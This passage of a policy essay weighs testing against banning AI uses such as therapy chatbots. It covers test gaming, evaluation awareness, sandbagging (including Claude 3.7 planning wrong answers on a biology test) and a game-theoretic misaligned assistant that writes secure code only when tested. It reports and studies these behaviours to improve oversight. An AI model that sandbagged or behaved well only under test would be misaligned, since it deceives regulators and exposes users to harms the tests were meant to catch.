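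The number 27 comes from a real case. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and developers advertise their places in its ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site let some companies test variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. If the 27 variants had been equally good and their scores had differed only through random error, the highest score would have been about two standard deviations above their true level.

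Singh and colleagues also found that companies received very unequal amounts of data from the site. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. Developers can use this data to train on past questions that resemble future ones. In their experiments, adding Arena data to a model's training data improved its results on Arena-style questions by up to 112%. A model trained this way may be better at such questions, but its score exaggerates how well it would do at anything else.

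Developers can sell a model without ranking well on Chatbot Arena. Passing a licensing test could be much more profitable than ranking well, so developers could be much more tempted to game the test, although a regulator can punish them in ways that a website can't.

### Falsifying the result

Falsification goes further than practice, because the developer gives the regulator something other than what it will sell. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped to expose this by measuring emissions while driving.

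An AI developer could send the regulator a more cautious version of its chatbot than the one it sells. The regulator can catch some substitutions by buying the product anonymously and repeating part of the test. A model might also behave differently under test without anyone planning it.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design Under Falsification*, ask how a regulator should design a test when applicants can secretly falsify what it measures, at a cost. The best test has a pass mark above the standard the regulator cares about. Suppose a safety score of 60 is good enough, and a developer can afford to fake up to 15 points. If the pass mark is 60, a model with a true score of 50 will pass. A pass mark of 75 excludes that model but still lets through one with a true score of 60, provided its developer fakes the full 15 points.

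Their best test also gives some unacceptable products a small chance of approval without faking, so developers have less to gain from faking a score that guarantees approval. This is uncomfortable for a safety regulator, who must knowingly accept some wrong approvals. It also depends on faking being difficult or expensive. If a developer can easily and cheaply raise any score to 100 by substituting another model, a higher pass mark won't help. The regulator then has to detect the substitution, or treat a pass as nearly worthless and consider a ban.

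### Fees and limits on profit

A regulator who can't make a test more accurate can raise the cost of applying. In the example where approval is worth $1 billion, a fee of just over $40 million on top of the $10 million trial would deter companies with ineffective drugs. A company with an effective drug would still expect a profit of about $750 million. But the fee would also deter a company whose effective drug could earn only $40 million, so it should depend on how much approval is worth.

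A deposit that the company loses only if its product fails would burden good applicants less. In the same example, it would have to be slightly larger, just over $42 million, because 5% of bad applicants would get it back. A company with an effective drug would lose the deposit 20% of the time, so it would cost such a company about $8.4 million on average. Small companies might still struggle to raise the money.

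In the model in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007), a higher submission cost leads to more wrong approvals. The regulator takes a company's willingness to pay this cost as a sign of quality, so it approves more submissions, including more bad ones. Tetenov's regulator avoids this by fixing the approval rule in advance. A regulator that charges a fee should therefore not become more lenient because applicants have paid.

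Carpenter and Ting tested their model on FDA approvals, treating a drug's later withdrawal in another developed country as one sign of a wrong approval. A 1992 law introduced fees but sped up reviews so much that they treat it as making submission less burdensome overall. Their model predicts fewer wrong approvals after the law, but the data support this only inconsistently. The evidence on company size is clearer. Among large companies' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced companies were less likely to be withdrawn abroad. Two applicants that pass the same test can therefore deserve different amounts of trust.

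Bates and colleagues would limit the reward instead. The regulator would cap each company's earnings according to the strength of its evidence, so that a company with a bad product could expect to earn no more than the trial cost. For a chatbot, the regulator might cap the number of paying users and raise the cap as evidence accumulates. This is a viable alternative to a ban because it doesn't require an estimate of how many bad models exist. However, the regulator would have to enforce the cap, and the first users would face some risk.

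### Secret tests, outside testers and liability

If the regulator keeps the questions secret, developers can't train on them. Secrecy works best when each developer gets few attempts, since every score reveals something about the questions. But deterrence relies on developers predicting whether they will pass, and a developer that can't check its own model against the standard will predict badly. The regulator can reduce this problem by publishing the standard and some sample questions while hiding the rest.

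An outside tester makes it harder for a developer to hide failed variants or substitute a different model. But a tester whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Doctronic's reviewing physicians are in a similar position, because they work for the company whose system they assess. A regulator can weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning testers itself and paying them from application fees.

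Liability reduces the profit from getting a bad model approved. In the drug example with a $10 million trial and a 5% false-approval rate, an ineffective drug is worth submitting only if approval brings in more than $200 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, a company would still submit an ineffective drug unless it expected approval to lead to at least $800 million in damages. If only half of such companies ever had to pay, the damages would have to be at least $1.6 billion. A company with much less money than that can go bankrupt instead of paying in full, so the threat may not deter it.

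*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies testing and liability in an economic model where nobody is sure how much harm a new algorithm will do to other people. Neither mandatory testing nor a requirement for regulatory approval is enough to produce the best outcome for society. If testing is cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. The combination plausibly works because testing can stop some of the algorithms whose damage would bankrupt their developers, while liability gives developers a reason to care about harms that the test misses.

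This result weakens the case for banning a use merely because developers will try to game the test. It applies less well to therapy chatbots than to, for example, software that damages a customer's machinery. A family might have to prove that a chatbot's advice caused a suicide, and the company that sold it might be three people renting a model, with too little money to pay damages. Such a company can also game a ban by selling the same chatbot as a "wellness companion", but the regulator might at least be able to check what the product does without measuring how well it does it.

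## Models that recognise when they are being tested

A regulator can punish a developer who submits a substitute model. But even an honest developer's model may behave better in a test than in real use if it can tell the two apart. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A test loses value when unacceptable models recognise it and behave well only there, because more of them then pass. Evaluation awareness alone doesn't have this effect, since a model that recognises a test may still behave as it always does.

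In the running example, the test passes 90% of acceptable models and 5% of unacceptable ones. Now suppose that a share w of the unacceptable models that would have failed recognise the test and pass as a result. The share of unacceptable models that pass rises to

f = 0.05 + 0.95w.

With prior odds of 0.25 and L = 2, a pass justifies deployment only if 0.25 × 0.9/f exceeds 2, so f must be below 0.1125.

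| Would-be failures that pass through recognition (w) | Unacceptable models that pass (f) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Value of the free test | Value of deploying whatever passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 18 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 3% | 7.9% | 11.5 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 6.6% | 11.25% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.7 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.9 | 0 | −1.42 |

The test becomes worthless once about one in 15 of the would-be failures passes this way. A regulator who knows this loses only the 0.10, because it can go back to refusing every model, but one who unknowingly keeps deploying whatever passes can lose much more. At w = 50%, the overall pass rate rises from 22% to 60%, which a regulator could easily mistake for progress in the technology.

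A longer test doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example, half a million simulated conversations could rule out a rare fatal response. But if the chatbot recognises the simulation, those conversations rule out the response only in simulations.

### Which tests recognition can spoil

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, concludes that it has become harder to test models' safety reliably before deployment, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

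Much of the wider "evaluation gap" between test results and real behaviour has nothing to do with models recognising tests. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but they did about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A regulator could fix that by writing a test that covers the errors that standard tests miss. Recognition is harder to fix, because a model may recognise the improved test too.

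How much recognition matters depends on what the regulator needs to know. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that even a test the model recognises can show the model's minimum capability. The AI system in Abràmoff and Lavin's trial, for example, could not have found most of the patients with diabetic eye disease without the skill to do so. Such a result is still good evidence if the main worry is incompetence. For a therapy chatbot, the worry is also about conduct, because a chatbot may be able to give a suicidal client a safe answer and still flatter the client's delusions in ordinary use.

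A test also can't easily show that a model lacks an ability, because the model may do worse on the test than it could. Researchers call this sandbagging and have observed it in experiments. Sandbagging leads to wrong approvals when a regulator requires the absence of a dangerous skill, but only to wrong refusals when it requires good performance. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, in a biology test whose documentation said that a high score would prevent deployment. The model first planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and gave the correct ones.

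### How well models can tell

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) directly measured how well AI models can tell evaluations from real use. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research programme LASR Labs collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models then judged the transcripts. Each answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a test suite or a live product. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

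The results are in AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from real use, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 judges scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights), the newest in each family did best. Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

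A test can still reveal failures if the model recognises only some of the test conversations. Suppose a model recognises 80% of them, and the other 20% are a random selection. In those 20% it behaves as it would in real use, so a tester needs five times as many conversations to see the same number of failures. But if the model recognises every test conversation of the kind in which it would do harm, running more of them won't reveal that harm.

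Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell a test from real use when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. They treat the scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also partly reflect writing style. All six models in one experiment rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores.

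Format mattered even more in a study of 37 smaller open-weight models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of the models did better than chance at recognising tests among chat transcripts. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. The best score fell to 0.622 when the researchers varied a prompt's format separately from its purpose, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. Much of the models' apparent ability was therefore a response to exam-like formatting, which a tester can remove.

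Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that testers would miss most cases of recognition if they discarded only those where a model writes that it suspects a test. In each of six open models, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which responses did contain one.

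### Whether models behave differently

To estimate w, a regulator needs to know how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, as one would expect if models behave better under observation, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt presented the situation as real.

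Presenting the situation as hypothetical had the opposite effect in some models, and raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one of them. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, another model flatly refused 16.5% of requests when they were presented as real and 10.7% when the same requests were presented as hypothetical. If a model treats a test as a hypothetical exercise, the test may make it look more dangerous than it is. That would lead to wrong refusals to deploy, but would not raise f.

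Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and description showed a statistically significant effect. The models that were best at spotting tests were also the least affected by how the researchers described a harmful request, so a regulator can't work out w from a high AUROC. However, these models were fairly small, and telling a model that it is being tested is different from the model recognising this itself.

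Evidence about newer models is patchier. *SayDo* (November 2026), a study of models that control robots, checked the models' visible reasoning during hazardous tasks for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed such suspicion and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, a test that the model always recognised would understate its rate of unsafe actions by more than a third. But the most obvious hazards may also look the most like tests, and the model might have handled those safely anyway. In one episode, the model suspected a test and considered that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

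The same study found no sign of suspicion in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. Given what Heidari and colleagues found, this is only weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. Anthropic says that another recent model, Claude Mythos 5, shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and doesn't always express it.

Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether an advanced model had harmful goals, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A regulator without a reliable assessment still has to decide whether to allow the model.

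Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. A model that acts more recklessly when it believes it is in a simulation could do real damage in such a case.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes comparing a model's behaviour on two versions of the same task, one that it recognises as a test and one that resembles real use. If the behaviour differs, anyone who relies on the test should restrict their safety claims accordingly. A regulator using this method would estimate f from the second version, provided that the model can't recognise that version as a test.

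### The evaluation game

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what a test can show when an AI system acts strategically. In their example, a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 test tasks. If it finds no insecure code, it deploys the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means it prefers to write insecure code once deployed. The company notices any insecure code in the tests.

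The simplest calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the situation. Its probability of passing 1,000 tests would then be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a pass would be almost conclusive.

A strategic, misaligned assistant that always knows when it is being tested can write secure code during the test and insecure code afterwards. It is then as certain to pass as an aligned one, so the probability of misalignment stays at 50% after a pass.

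If the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, it has to use the same rate of insecure code, x, in both. A higher rate does more of what it prefers after deployment but makes deployment less likely. If it gains nothing from writing secure code, its best rate maximises

(1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000x,

which gives x = 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

| What a misaligned assistant can tell | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Insecure programs if it is deployed |
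|---|---|---|---|
| Not strategic, fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from real tasks | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Can always tell | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

In the middle case, more than a third of misaligned assistants pass, so the test is mediocre at identifying them, but it limits the damage they do after passing. The company can expect about 2 insecure programs, averaged over both kinds of assistant, compared with 5,000 if a misaligned assistant can always tell when it is being tested. In the terms used earlier, a test that models can't recognise can lower L as well as f. A regulator who considered only the share of bad models that pass would undervalue such a test.

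Partial recognition falls between these cases, but more testing doesn't always help. Suppose some real tasks contain a clear sign that they are real, and no test contains that sign. A misaligned assistant might then behave well whenever the sign is absent, and the company would learn nothing from a thousand more tests. If instead the assistant recognises only some of the tests, running more of them can improve the chance of catching it. A regulator should therefore find out what real use contains that the test lacks before paying for a longer test.

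*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that a similar problem arises even when a model isn't deliberately behaving differently in tests, as when nobody has tested a self-driving car in snow. Suppose a model fails only under a condition that occurs in one in a million test cases but one in ten real cases. A test with 100,000 cases would miss the condition 90% of the time.

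Kovařík and colleagues stress that their models are simple illustrations, and that their argument requires an AI system only to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, not to have desires or understanding. They give an example from research on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve. When researchers removed organisms that copied themselves quickly during tests, the remaining population evolved into organisms that copied themselves slowly during tests and quickly the rest of the time. Developers who repeatedly discard models that fail a test could conceivably produce a similar result unintentionally.

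Utah's test of Legion's prescription system comes close to the middle case, because the physicians check real renewals. As long as nothing in a request shows whether a physician will review it, the system can't behave well only on the requests that are reviewed. In the first stage, physicians also check renewals early enough to protect patients. This approach is much harder to apply to therapy, where a client hears the chatbot's answer immediately.

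### Replaying real conversations

A tester can also make a test hard to recognise by building it from records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes OpenAI's method for doing this, called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes a random sample of conversations between users and an earlier model and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another AI model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. After release, OpenAI can repeat the measurement on users' conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecast was.

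The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. For the kinds that involved forbidden content, it was right 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, were right 54% of the time on the same kinds, little better than chance. The existing tests don't measure other kinds of misbehaviour.

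Replaying real conversations also greatly reduced evaluation awareness. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. If bad models pass mainly because they recognise tests, replaying real conversations could reverse most of the rise in f.

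The forecasts were less impressive as estimates of how often misbehaviour would occur. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The data didn't support this. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, roughly what chance would give. They did better on large changes, and were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This makes the failure less damaging, because a regulator most needs a forecast when a new model differs a lot from the last one.

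A regulator would worry more that the team underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team forecast this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and estimate that without them the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If a regulator will tolerate a certain harm in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, it should approve only models with a forecast below 4 to allow for a 2.5-fold error. To allow for a 21-fold error, it would need a forecast below about 0.5, which many good models might not meet.

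The method can also miss rare harms. The team claimed only that it would notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations. The therapy chatbots in the earlier example cause a death once in 100,000 conversations, which is below that threshold. A larger sample would lower the threshold, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. And because the method examines only the next reply, it could miss harm that builds up over weeks of therapy.

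### Uses with no records to replay

Deployment simulation requires records of earlier use, so a ban may prevent regulators from using a method that could justify lifting the ban. For example, if Illinois regulators wanted to replay conversations between clients and AI therapists, they would find no lawful ones from within the state after August 2025.

Public data can partly fill the gap. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. In 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than guessing. These results may overstate how well public data would work for a banned use, because WildChat consists of ordinary conversations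 with earlier ChatGPT models and the researchers used it to predict ordinary conversations with later ones.

Records from similar uses may be closer to what a regulator needs. The *International AI Safety Report* cites data indicating that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis. A regulator could ask a developer to replay these users' conversations with a proposed therapy model, or look for records from a state that permits AI therapy. But clients may say different things to a product presented as a therapist. The regulator would also depend on the developer for the records, and probably for the test itself. If it can't get suitable records or check how the developer used them, it will have to rely on tests that the model may recognise.

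## Why a decision-maker may commit in advance not to test

Even with a reliable test, a regulator may not act on the result. Good's theorem assumes that whoever orders the test will choose the best option afterwards, and that the possibility of testing does not change how anyone else behaves. Either assumption may fail in government. The officials who decide after the test may care more about the next election than the legislators who ordered it, and developers may invest because they expect any refusal to be temporary. A legislature that foresees these problems can sometimes do better by banning the use before anyone tests the model.

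### Plans that nobody will keep

Economists used to think that a policymaker with discretion, who picks the best action at each moment, could do at least as well as one bound by a rule. Their argument, as the economist Stanley Fischer explained in 1988, was that a policymaker with discretion could always do what the rule prescribed. Free information looks harmless for much the same reason, since an agent can always ignore it.

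*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the argument fails when people act now on what they expect the government to do later. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Suppose, using invented figures, that living there is worth $10 million to the people who would build, that floods would eventually do $50 million of damage, and that dams would cost $30 million. Once the houses are up, the government should build the dams. People foresee this and build the houses, so society gains $10 million and spends $30 million. The government could announce that it will never build dams, but nobody would believe it. The paper concludes that the houses go up unless a law forbids them.

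Their general result concerns a missing term. Let x₁ be what people do first, π₂ the policy the government chooses later, and S the value of the outcome to society. In choosing π₂, the best plan takes account of

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (dS/dx₁),

which is how much the expected policy changes people's earlier choice, times how much society gains from that change. A government with discretion leaves this term out, because x₁ is already in the past when it chooses π₂. Discretion is as good as the best plan only when the term is zero. The policymakers in this model are neither short-sighted nor ignorant, and everyone agrees on the goal.

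A pilot of a therapy chatbot could have the same problem. Suppose a state promises to withdraw the chatbot if it fails, but by the time the results arrive, clinics have laid off therapists and thousands of clients depend on it. If keeping an unacceptable chatbot does 2 units of damage and withdrawing it does 3, a regulator who cares only about the clients will keep it. A developer who expects this has a reason to sign up clients as fast as possible. The problem is much smaller if the test comes before release, when no clients depend on the product, although investors and employees still do.

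Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, shows that a regulator may also need to commit to approving systems that pass its tests. Once somebody has invented a product, society does best to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expected that, fewer people would invent things. Similarly, a developer may not pay to make a chatbot safe if it suspects that the regulator will refuse it even after it passes.

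### Ignorance as self-discipline

*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies a person who will later be tempted by something that may harm them, and who can learn for free how harmful it is. If the person can't commit to future choices, it can be better to stop learning at some point. When it is, all of the person's successive selves are better off than they would be with complete information.

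The same thing can happen when a legislature orders a test and other officials use the result to decide whether to deploy. Suppose a chatbot would bring 1 unit of benefit before the next election and then do either 1.5 or 3 units of harm, with equal probability. The legislature gives full weight to the later harm, but the officials give it half weight.

Without a test, the officials expect 2.25 units of harm but count it as 1.125, which is more than the benefit of 1 unit, so they refuse the chatbot. If a free test shows that the harm would be 3, they count it as 1.5 and still refuse. But if the test shows 1.5, they count it as 0.75 and approve a chatbot that does a net 0.5 units of damage. The legislature should expect the free test to cause a net loss of 0.25 units on average. If some chatbots did less than 1 unit of harm, the test would also lead the officials to approve some that do more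 good than harm, and the legislature would have to weigh those gains against this loss.

Ignorance protects the public here only because the officials refuse untested chatbots. People can also use ignorance as an excuse. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of people choosing a meal ignored free information about its calories, and those at risk of overeating ate significantly more as a result. A government that neither tests a use nor bans it may also be avoiding evidence to give itself an excuse.

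### A small chance of overruling the test

In the running example, where an unacceptable model does 2 units of damage, the free test is worth 0.10 units per model. Now suppose that a model that fails gets approved anyway with probability q, because its developer lobbies for it or because somebody has already spent too much on it to give it up. Deploying every model that fails would have an expected utility of 0.02 − 1.52 = −1.50, so the testing policy is now worth

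0.10 − 1.5q.

This is below zero, the value of a ban, once q exceeds about 6.7%.

| Chance that a failed model gets approved (q) | Value of testing | Share of approved models that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.10 | 0% |
| 5% | +0.025 | 15% |
| 6.7% | 0 | 19% |
| 20% | −0.20 | 41% |
| 100% | −1.40 | 78% |

The threshold is low because 78% of models fail the test, and nearly all of those are unacceptable. A more accurate test would raise the threshold only a little. Even an infallible test, worth 0.20, would be worse than a ban if officials approved more than 12.5% of the models that failed it.

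Some of these reversals would correct the test's mistakes. But 38 unacceptable models fail for each acceptable one that does, and an unacceptable model does twice as much harm as an acceptable one does good. An appeals process therefore improves on the test only if an acceptable model is more than 76 times as likely to win its appeal as an unacceptable one, and lobbying is unlikely to be that selective.

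The calculation also assumes that models whose developers have influence in government have no more users than other models. If developers lobby hardest for their most widely used models, q understates the damage. Suppose officials approve only 5% of the models that fail, but these have three times as many users as the average model. This does as much damage as a q of 15%, and testing is worth −0.125.

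### Whether test results hold

Nobody seems to have measured q for AI, but there is reason to think it is often above 6.7%. In a study of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings. Someone else has to refuse the deployment when the result is bad, and that person may have other priorities.

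Developers have also loosened their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it then requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Under Version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing alone, because it thinks the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

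Both companies gave competition as a reason, and it's a decent one. But it was just as foreseeable when they made the original commitments, so this is a fairly clear case of a plan that looked best when it was made and worse when it had to be kept. Neither change is evidence that a company deployed a model that had failed a test, so the changes can't be used to estimate q.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

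In 2026, Anthropic kept its bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, despite heavy pressure from a customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025, the Department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept these two.

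On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the Department's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

Its chief executive gave different reasons for the bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the Department on making them more reliable. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Better test results should eventually end the weapons ban, but a more capable model would make the surveillance ban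 more important, because Amodei worries that AI can assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

The division isn't exact. Amodei also thought autonomous weapons needed oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, so a more reliable model would not be enough. In emails that the district court quotes, Anthropic also objected to surveillance on the practical ground that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A better model could fix that problem, but the objection of principle would remain.

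Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the restrictions would have prevented little that the Department wanted to do at the time. But it would not accept a supplier having the power to enforce them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department's other vendors would never have a veto over it.

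A contract that allows all lawful uses permits more whenever the law does. Amodei argued that the law already permits too much, because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A ban written into the contract would have been a commitment that held even if the Department changed its mind or Congress changed the law.

But a supplier's commitment also creates a risk for the customer. In March, Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the Department ordered its removal within 180 days. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). One of the majority's reasons was that a dispute over whether the restrictions covered an overseas military operation already under way had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic suggested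 that the dispute was a misunderstanding. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) had said that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military. A customer should in principle find it easier to plan around a ban on a whole use context than around a supplier who judges each operation, but only if both sides agree on what the ban covers.

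The Department also declined to decide case by case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than face the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. Hegseth's decision excluded one company's models from all the Department's uses but left those uses open to the company's competitors, so it was not a categorical prohibition in the sense used here.

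A month before that decision, the district court had set aside a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked in October for a rehearing of the appeal and that the case was still open in November.

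Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). So a company can hold to a ban at great expense. Anthropic held to its ban based on present reliability as firmly as to its ban based on principle, though by then it had given up most of its other restrictions. With only one case, it's hard to know whether these two bans survived because they were few and simple or because Anthropic cared about them most.

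### Agreements among rivals

When one supplier refuses a use, it may go ahead with another. Amodei's March statement mentions that the Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal around the time the government cut Anthropic off. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeal ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If every supplier observed a ban, none would lose the business to a competitor, but the ban would need the support of governments, which are also the customers.

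The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with strong means of enforcement. Its examples include uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and capabilities, such as copying itself without permission. Without testing models, governments could enforce only the bans on uses.

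Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their own options, since this changes what others expect of them. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he used a related idea to explain why rivals may find a complete ban easier to keep than a partial one, with poison gas as his example. Two enemies who can hardly communicate can both understand "no gas", but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and each side will suspect the other of answering those questions in its own favour. A rule that AI may do something only if it is "reliable enough" leaves similar questions open.

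Rivals also need to be able to catch each other cheating. Suppose each side would gain 4 units by secretly breaking an agreement but lose 10 if the other side found out and abandoned it. Each side then does better on average by complying if the chance of discovery is above 40%. A ban on selling AI therapy to the public could easily meet that threshold, because an inspector can open the app. A shared test standard might not, because each side would have to let its rival examine its best models or trust its rival's reports.

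For military uses, the advantage may disappear. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions on the Department and could not directly see how the Department used Claude. If a supplier can't see whether its own customer is keeping to a ban, a foreign government will find it even harder. The same drone might wait for a person's approval or fire without it, depending on a software setting. A ban on putting AI in charge of such weapons would be simple to state but very hard to check, and a test standard would be no easier to check.

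### Bans can give way too

The obvious objection to all of this is that the pressure that overturns a test result can also repeal a ban. Let r be the chance that the ban gives way and every model gets deployed untested. In the running example the ban is then worth −1.40r, while testing is still worth 0.10 − 1.5q. If the two are equally fragile, so that r = q, testing is better by

0.10 × (1 − q),

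which is positive unless both are certain to fail. Models that fail the test do as much damage under one policy as under the other, and testing also lets through the ones that pass. The argument for committing to a ban therefore depends on the ban being harder to overturn than a test result.

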